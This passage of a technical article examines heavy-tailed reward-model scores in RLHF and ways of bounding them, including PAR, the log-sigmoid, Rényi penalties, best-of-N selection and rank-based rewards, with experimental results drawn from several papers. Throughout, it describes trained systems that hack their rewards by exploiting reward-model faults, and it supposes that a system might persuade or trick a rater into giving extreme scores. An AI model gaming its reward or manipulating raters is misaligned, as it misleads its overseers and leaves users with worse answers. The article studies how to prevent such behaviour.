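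The prizes also differ, because someone who wins $2^{20}$ coins in the St. Petersburg game really has that many coins, whereas an answer that scores a million is much more likely to have exploited an error in the reward model than to be a million times as useful as an ordinary one. Much of the philosophical case against bounded utility is that it ignores real value above the ceiling, such as additional lives saved, but a ceiling on reward scores loses no such value if the extreme scores are errors.

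Sometimes the extreme values are real, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading system. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if developers compress profits into a narrow range, training gives the system no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

A real reward model's scores cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because the model accepts only texts of limited length, so it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. Kwa and colleagues call a score effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range. The figures in the worked example would barely change if no score exceeded a trillion.

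### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They also had the language model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 short texts, which they scored with Starling.

The Pythia-based model's scores on random sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the written texts. Starling's scores on random sequences had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and were harder to interpret because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail in the strict sense. The written texts are the better test because training starts from a language model rather than random tokens.

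An automated search for high-scoring inputs also found little to exploit. The best one scored 2.24 on Starling, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the starting policy but would raise the average score by only about 0.02 (the paper reports 0.026, but its own figures give 0.019). If scores were normally distributed, the best use of 13 nats would raise the average by about five standard deviations. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it does not rule out more exploitable ones.

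Both reward models are now old, but newer ones give similar results. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) used a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The scores as a whole were not quite normally distributed, but the top fifth closely followed the tail of a normal distribution. Scores for nine other partial answers showed a similar pattern. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar requests.

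None of these samples can show what happens at one in 100 million. If one answer in 100,000 triggers a fault that produces enormous scores, a sample of 16,000 has an 85% chance of containing no such answer. Estimates of the tail's shape are also imprecise. Statisticians often describe the shape with a number $\xi$, which is 0 for an exponential tail and 0.5 for the $1/t^2$ tail in the worked example. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the large-sample standard error of the usual estimate, which is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt n$ when $n$ observations lie in the tail. With 100 such observations and a true $\xi$ of 0, the standard error is 0.1, so an estimate of 0.15 would not be good evidence of a heavy tail.

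Future systems' scores may have heavier tails. The companion article notes that systems trained in simulated physical worlds often exploit faults that produce values thousands of times larger than normal. It also warns that a system might persuade a human rater, or trick another model acting as one, into writing an extremely high number on an unbounded scale. The willingness-to-pay form that Whitfill and Slocum gave their raters used an unbounded scale.

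### Training on an artificially heavy tail

Because ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues made one heavy-tailed. They took a small reward model's scores, raised the absolute value of each to the power 6, 8 or 10, and kept its sign. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the new scores. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The order of the answers stays the same, so a rater's choice between any two would fit the new scores as well as the old. They used a larger reward model, which played no part in training, as a stand-in for true value.

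As the policy moved away from its starting point under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the larger reward model's score rose at first and then collapsed. The effect became clearer at higher powers. The experiment is good evidence that the size of the top scores can ruin training even if their order stays the same. It is weaker evidence about true value, because the larger reward model also makes errors.

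Zhang and colleagues had better results when they replaced KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The change in the worked example has a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats but a Rényi divergence of 4.6. For the three policies in the earlier table, the Rényi divergence rises from about 9 to 18 to 28 as the KL divergence falls towards zero. In the experiments, the larger model's score usually rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. There was a similar contrast in a further test, in which a system learned to exploit a newer reward model with nonsensical text.

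Zhang and colleagues also prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in average score if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some positive $K$ and $\theta$. The result covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as the $1/t^2$ tail in the worked example. Bounding each score limits the gain without any assumption about the tail.

### Choosing the best of many answers

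Best-of-$N$ selection can also exploit a reward model's errors, without any training. A language model writes $N$ answers to a request, and the system returns the one with the highest score. With 64 answers, the returned answer comes from the top 1% of the score distribution nearly half the time.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method when the true value has an upper limit. If the errors are independent of the true value and normally distributed, the winner's average true value approaches the maximum as $N$ grows. If the errors instead have an exponential tail, this average levels off below the maximum, and if the tail is heavier, it eventually falls back to the average for a randomly chosen answer. If the worst answers have the most variable errors, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random choice.

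A similar pattern appears in real scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, applied six recent reward models to a dataset of mathematics and programming problems. It contains 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had more variable ones. When both groups' scores are normally distributed, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

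$$N^*=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers average 1 point more and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, $N^*$ is about 3,000, but if it is 1.5, $N^*$ is only about 7.

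Bounding the score does much less in best-of-$N$ selection than in training. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so applying a curve that levels off but never stops rising leaves every choice the same. A hard cap creates ties among the answers above it, but it doesn't help if a wrong answer below the cap outscores the right one.

Gui and colleagues also examined existing sets of 32 answers per request, written by four language models for five kinds of task. Extra answers rarely made the result worse, and every clear failure was in code generation. In a separate experiment with up to 256 answers per mathematics problem, one reward model failed when it was given the answers without the questions. The share of problems it got right peaked at $N=4$ and was 6 percentage points lower at $N=256$. A test that stopped at four answers would have missed this decline. Gui and colleagues prove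 that no finite set of answers can rule out a decline at some larger $N$.

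## Putting a ceiling on a learned reward

Collecting bounded ratings does not produce a bounded reward model. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a linear layer that outputs a single number, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes. This layer multiplies each of the model's internal features of a text, $z_k$, by a weight $w_k$ and adds up the results:

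$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,z_k(x,y).$$

The formula does not limit the total score. Suppose developers train such a model on ratings from 0 to 100, and the only feature that matters is the number of facts in an answer. The training answers contain up to 10 facts and gain about 10 points for each, so the model learns a weight of 10. An unfamiliar answer with 30 facts then scores 300, although raters could give it at most 100.

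Developers can cap a learned reward by passing the reward model's output $s$ through the sigmoid, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, the S-shaped curve that the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn a score difference into a probability. The score $100\,\sigma(s)$ then stays between 0 and 100.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, note that a model trained on yes-or-no labels can output the log-odds that an answer is good, which can be any number. The probability lies between 0 and 1, so developers can bound the reward by using it instead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that the usual reward model returns one score with no measure of its uncertainty, so a score of 300 would look as trustworthy as any other.

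### Ways to limit the score

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and transform its score $r$ before using it in training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several transformations.

| Method | Reward used in training | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | $\min(r,\,5)$ | At most 5, no minimum |
| Standardising | $(r-\mu)/s$ | None |
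| Clipping to a running range | $\min(\max(r,\,\mu-s),\,\mu+s)$ | Upper and lower limits that move |
| Min-max rescaling | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 0 and 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | Below 0, no minimum |
| Preference as Reward (PAR) | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 0 and 1 |

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores so far. The reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ comes from other answers to the same request.

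A fixed ceiling is the simplest method, but without a natural zero for the scores, a ceiling that suits one request may not suit another. Clipping to a running range lets the ceiling rise with the scores. Suppose the ceiling is one standard deviation above the running mean. If scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 2. If training raises the mean to 4 and the standard deviation stays the same, the ceiling rises to 5, so the system can keep gaining reward by pushing its scores up.

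Min-max rescaling keeps every reward between 0 and 1, but at any given moment it only changes the zero and the unit. Suppose scores have run from 0 to 10, so an ordinary answer with a score of 5 gets a reward of 0.5. If a faulty answer then scores 1,000, it gets a reward of 1, and the ordinary answer's reward drops to 0.005. The faulty answer is still worth 200 times as much as the ordinary one, so rescaling doesn't make a long shot less attractive relative to an ordinary answer. It does hold the system close to its starting point, because dividing all rewards by 1,000 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL penalty's coefficient $\beta$ by 1,000.

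### Rewarding the probability of a good answer

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid from a goal. They wanted the trained system to favour answers in proportion to the probability that each is good. They therefore made the reward $u$ the logarithm of that probability. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$, by which the best policy under a KL penalty reweights each answer, then becomes

$$e^{\ln P(\text{good})/\beta}=P(\text{good})^{1/\beta}.$$

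An answer counts as good if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer. The Bradley-Terry model gives this preference a probability of $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, and the transformed reward is the log of this probability, $\ln\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$.

Training on the log-sigmoid instead of the raw score makes a large difference for answers that are already good. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their raw scores differ by 2.3. With $\beta=1$, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01. With $\beta=0.1$, the factors are about ten billion and 1.09.

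Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers to each request. In evaluations by two larger models, the transformed reward did better at every distance from the starting model. It also produced fewer answers with very high or very low scores.

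Neither part of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as expected, since it shifts all scores for a request by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse. The zero point is then the same for every request, so the curve can level off while answers to one request are still poor and have almost no effect on another request.

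PAR drops the logarithm. Fu and colleagues compare each new answer with up to ten answers from the starting model and average the results:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\bigl(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\bigr).$$

The bounded reward is the reward model's estimate of how often a rater would prefer the new answer to one from the starting model. An answer as good as the starting model's scores 0.5, halfway between the floor of 0 and the ceiling of 1. A gamble between the floor and the ceiling must therefore succeed more than half the time to score higher on average.

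### The PAR experiments

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter language model, on about 33,000 requests from the public dataset UltraFeedback. Their reward model matched about 70% of the preferences in the test data. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm, and then had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare each trained system's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of requests, and are corrected for length. MT-Bench is a two-turn conversation test scored out of 10.

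| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Untransformed | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to a running range | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the untransformed reward made the system's responses much worse. When asked for presentation slides about microchips in aerospace, it strung technical and poetic words together into nonsense. In another run, a system asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas praised the beaches at length and gave no comparison.

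The clipped reward was bounded at every moment and still failed completely, so a bound alone is not enough. The moving ceiling may explain the failure, but Fu and colleagues did not test this. A bounded sigmoid with no reference score also did worse than PAR, as did a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x=r-r_{\text{ref}}$. At $x=0$, where training starts, the steeper sigmoid's curve is nearly 700 times flatter than PAR's. The system trained with it improved slowly at first and later exploited the reward model.

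Fu and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that a reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. They suggest that low scores are safer to optimise than high ones, and one of their measurements supports this. The reward model's estimated probability that an answer beats the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, but tracked them less closely beyond that.

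The most direct test of a ceiling capped the reward at fixed limits, such as $\min(r,5)$. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy score and improved the win rate, but so did raising the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 without a ceiling. The benefit may therefore come from weaker optimisation of the reward model, which does not require a ceiling.

The same doubt affects the main comparison, which used a penalty weight of 0.005. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so an extra point of raw score adds at most 0.25 to the PAR reward. This makes the same penalty at least four times as strong relative to the reward as in untransformed training. Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by trying many penalty weights for each reward.

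PAR also did little to improve the best result reached during training. Its main advantage was that performance stayed high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training. When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, the win rate remained fairly high for PAR but fell for min-max rescaling and for WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and had achieved a 60.7% win rate in the original comparison.

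### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with the untransformed reward on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, with OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with the untransformed reward, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell and Gemma2-9B collapsed completely. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed with the untransformed reward, but its win rate stayed above 60% with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward.

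An older algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), gave mixed results. The win rate of Gemma2-2B ended at 40% with the untransformed reward and about 74% with PAR. PAR also prevented a collapse in Gemma2-9B, though the win rate improved only modestly. The other two models were stable with both rewards.

The differences were smaller under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each request and compares them. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the untransformed reward and ended near 62% with PAR. Direct preference optimisation outperformed both on that model, at about 74%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the untransformed reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%.

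Two of the researchers also judged 200 comparisons between PAR-trained systems and the starting model. They preferred the trained system 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%, though each agreed with GPT-5-nano on only about three quarters of the individual comparisons. These results support the claim that PAR improved on the starting model, but they don't test how PAR ranks against other rewards, because the raters saw no answers from systems trained on those.

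### Stabler training and rare extreme scores

PPO and A2C train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. The system learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the critic's prediction. Fu and colleagues conjecture that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable, and that this causes erratic updates. They recorded a smaller and steadier prediction error with PAR, but they did not vary the critic's error separately from the rest of training.

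They support the conjecture with a theorem. If the reward at each step is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts reward one step later. Their experiments used $\gamma=0.999$, so the theorem allows a variance of up to a million. That limit is far too loose to explain the difference they observed.

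PAR had a smaller effect with GRPO, which fits the conjecture because GRPO has no critic. But GRPO also limits extreme rewards by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of five, the result can never exceed 2, however high the best answer's raw score is. This ceiling may explain why PAR had less effect, and the experiments cannot separate that explanation from the absence of a critic.

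None of these results measures protection against rare extreme scores. In catastrophic Goodhart, nearly all answers stay the same and a tiny share earn enormous scores. In Fu and colleagues' failed runs, nearly every answer got worse, so win rates fell to almost zero. A test set of 256 requests would probably miss a fault that appeared in one answer in 10,000. To measure this protection, researchers could plant a rare, high-scoring fault in a reward model, train with and without a ceiling, and count how often each system exploits it. Using an algorithm with no critic would rule out the other explanation, as long as the algorithm did not rescale rewards as GRPO does.

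### Squashing scores changes the gambles

A sigmoid preserves the ranking of answers but, like any nonlinear rescaling, can change the ranking of gambles between them. With raw scores of 0, 2 and 5, an even chance of 0 or 5 has an expected score of 2.5, which is higher than a sure 2. After a sigmoid, the scores are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.99, so the gamble's expected score is 0.75, which is lower than the sure outcome's 0.88.

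The result also depends on the reference score. The table compares a sure outcome scored 2 with a gamble between outcomes scored 5 and 0. It gives the probability of the outcome scored 5 that makes the two options equally good.

| Reward | Reference at 0 | Reference at 2 | Reference at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| PAR | 77% | 46% | 8% |
| Log-sigmoid | 82% | 69% | 45% |

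The log-sigmoid is more risk-averse than the raw score in every column. PAR is more risk-averse when the outcomes lie above the reference but much more risk-seeking when they lie below it, because the lower half of the sigmoid gets steeper as scores rise. A developer who chooses PAR to discourage long shots may therefore encourage them on requests where the system does worse than its starting model.

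This matters most for harmful answers. In the paracetamol example, the rater would accept a gamble between the excellent answer and the lethal one, instead of the dangerous error, only if the excellent answer had at least a 95% chance. If the excellent answer scores the same as the reference, the dangerous error 5 points less and the lethal answer 10 points less, PAR converts these scores to 0.5, 0.0067 and 0.00005. The same gamble is then worth taking at only a 1.3% chance of the excellent answer. The log-sigmoid keeps the two harmful answers about 5 points apart, but it has no lower limit.

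An imposed ceiling thus reflects the designer's attitude to risk, not the raters'. Raters' choices between finished answers do not reveal their attitude to risk. PAR's expected score is an estimate of how often the system's answer would beat the reference. Maximising it makes sense for someone who cares only about winning comparisons, but a rater may also care a great deal about the size of each win or loss.

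A standard gamble would measure the rater's own attitude to risk. Suppose the dangerous error, the vague answer and the excellent answer have raw scores of 0, 2 and 5. The rater wanted a 90% chance of the excellent answer before giving up the vague one, and none of the rewards in the table implies a threshold that high. The curve $1-e^{-1.14r}$ does, and it levels off at 1. But many other curves also fit that single answer, including some with no ceiling, so the designer would still be choosing how the curve behaves at higher scores.

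Even a well-chosen curve cannot fully correct Bradley-Terry scores. Raters reject the dangerous error and the misspelled copy of the excellent answer equally often, so both would get the same reward. Separating them requires information about how much each difference matters, such as raters' answers about lotteries.

### A curve from economics

Economists have long used curves that express aversion to risk, and Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, applied one to rewards. They started from the Inada conditions, which require each extra unit of a good to add less utility than the last, with the gain shrinking to zero as the amount grows and becoming enormous as the amount approaches zero. Their transformation is

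$$u(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-a}-1}{1-a} & \text{if } r>\tau,\\[2mm] k\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ marks a satisfactory score, $a$ sets how quickly further gains lose value, and $k$ sets the penalty for falling short. When $a=1$, the upper part becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. The curve has a ceiling only if $a>1$, and that ceiling is $1/(a-1)$.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, and transformed only the harmlessness score. After trying several settings, they chose $a=1$, $k=2$ and $\tau=0$. Their reward was therefore unbounded in both directions. The transform would reduce a raw harmlessness score of a million to 13.8, but it set no upper limit.

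A larger language model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the resulting system with one trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the transformed system won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that were not ties. The next table shows what happened when Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed each half of the transformation.

| Transformation of harmlessness | Untied harmlessness comparisons won | Untied helpfulness comparisons won |
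|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 75% | 52% |
| Logarithm above the threshold only | 88% | 7% |
| Double penalty below the threshold only | 65% | 60% |

The logarithm, the half of the curve that resembles a ceiling, added little that was clearly good. With the logarithm alone, the system avoided harm largely by declining to answer, and 82% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. The double penalty alone kept most of the benefit and made the system more helpful.

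Chance may also explain much of the main result. In the 2025 version, one alternative setting only adds 3 to every helpfulness score, which cannot change which policy is best. The system trained this way won 75% of untied harmlessness comparisons and 52% of untied helpfulness comparisons against the plain sum, matching the chosen transformation. Adding 5 instead gave 47% for harmlessness and 57% for helpfulness. The differences between these systems must come from the randomness or mechanics of training, and they are as large as the effect attributed to the transformation.

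### Replacing scores with ranks

A later method, from *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025), bounds the reward by using a score's rank instead of its size. An answer's reward is the share of the starting model's answers to the same request that score no higher. An answer at the 90th percentile gets 0.9, and no answer can get more than 1.

Their reason was partly computational. They train the system to match the best policy under a KL penalty directly. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting policy. Rare high scores dominate this average. For normally distributed scores with a variance of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate of $Z$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no sampling is necessary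 to find the average:

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\bigl(e^{1/\beta}-1\bigr).$$

When $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200 and the largest possible value of $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 22,000, so the best policy can make an answer at most ten times as likely as it was before training. An answer that started at one in 100 million can rise only to one in 10 million, compared with one in 4,500 under the general limit for rewards between 0 and 1. The tenfold limit is exact for the best policy, but a real system only approximates that policy, and developers have to estimate each rank from a limited number of sampled answers.

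On programming problems, a system trained with ranks passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimisation and 20.9% for the starting model. Matrenok and colleagues also report that their method had the best overall results on conversation tests. These results do not isolate the effect of the bound, because their method also learns from one answer at a time, while the competing methods learn from differences between pairs of answers.

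Ranks also remove most of the information in a rater's utilities. Suppose the excellent paracetamol answer is at the 99th percentile of the starting model's answers, and a rare answer above it recognises meningitis. The two answers' rewards differ by at most 0.01, although the rater gave them utilities of 1 and 5.
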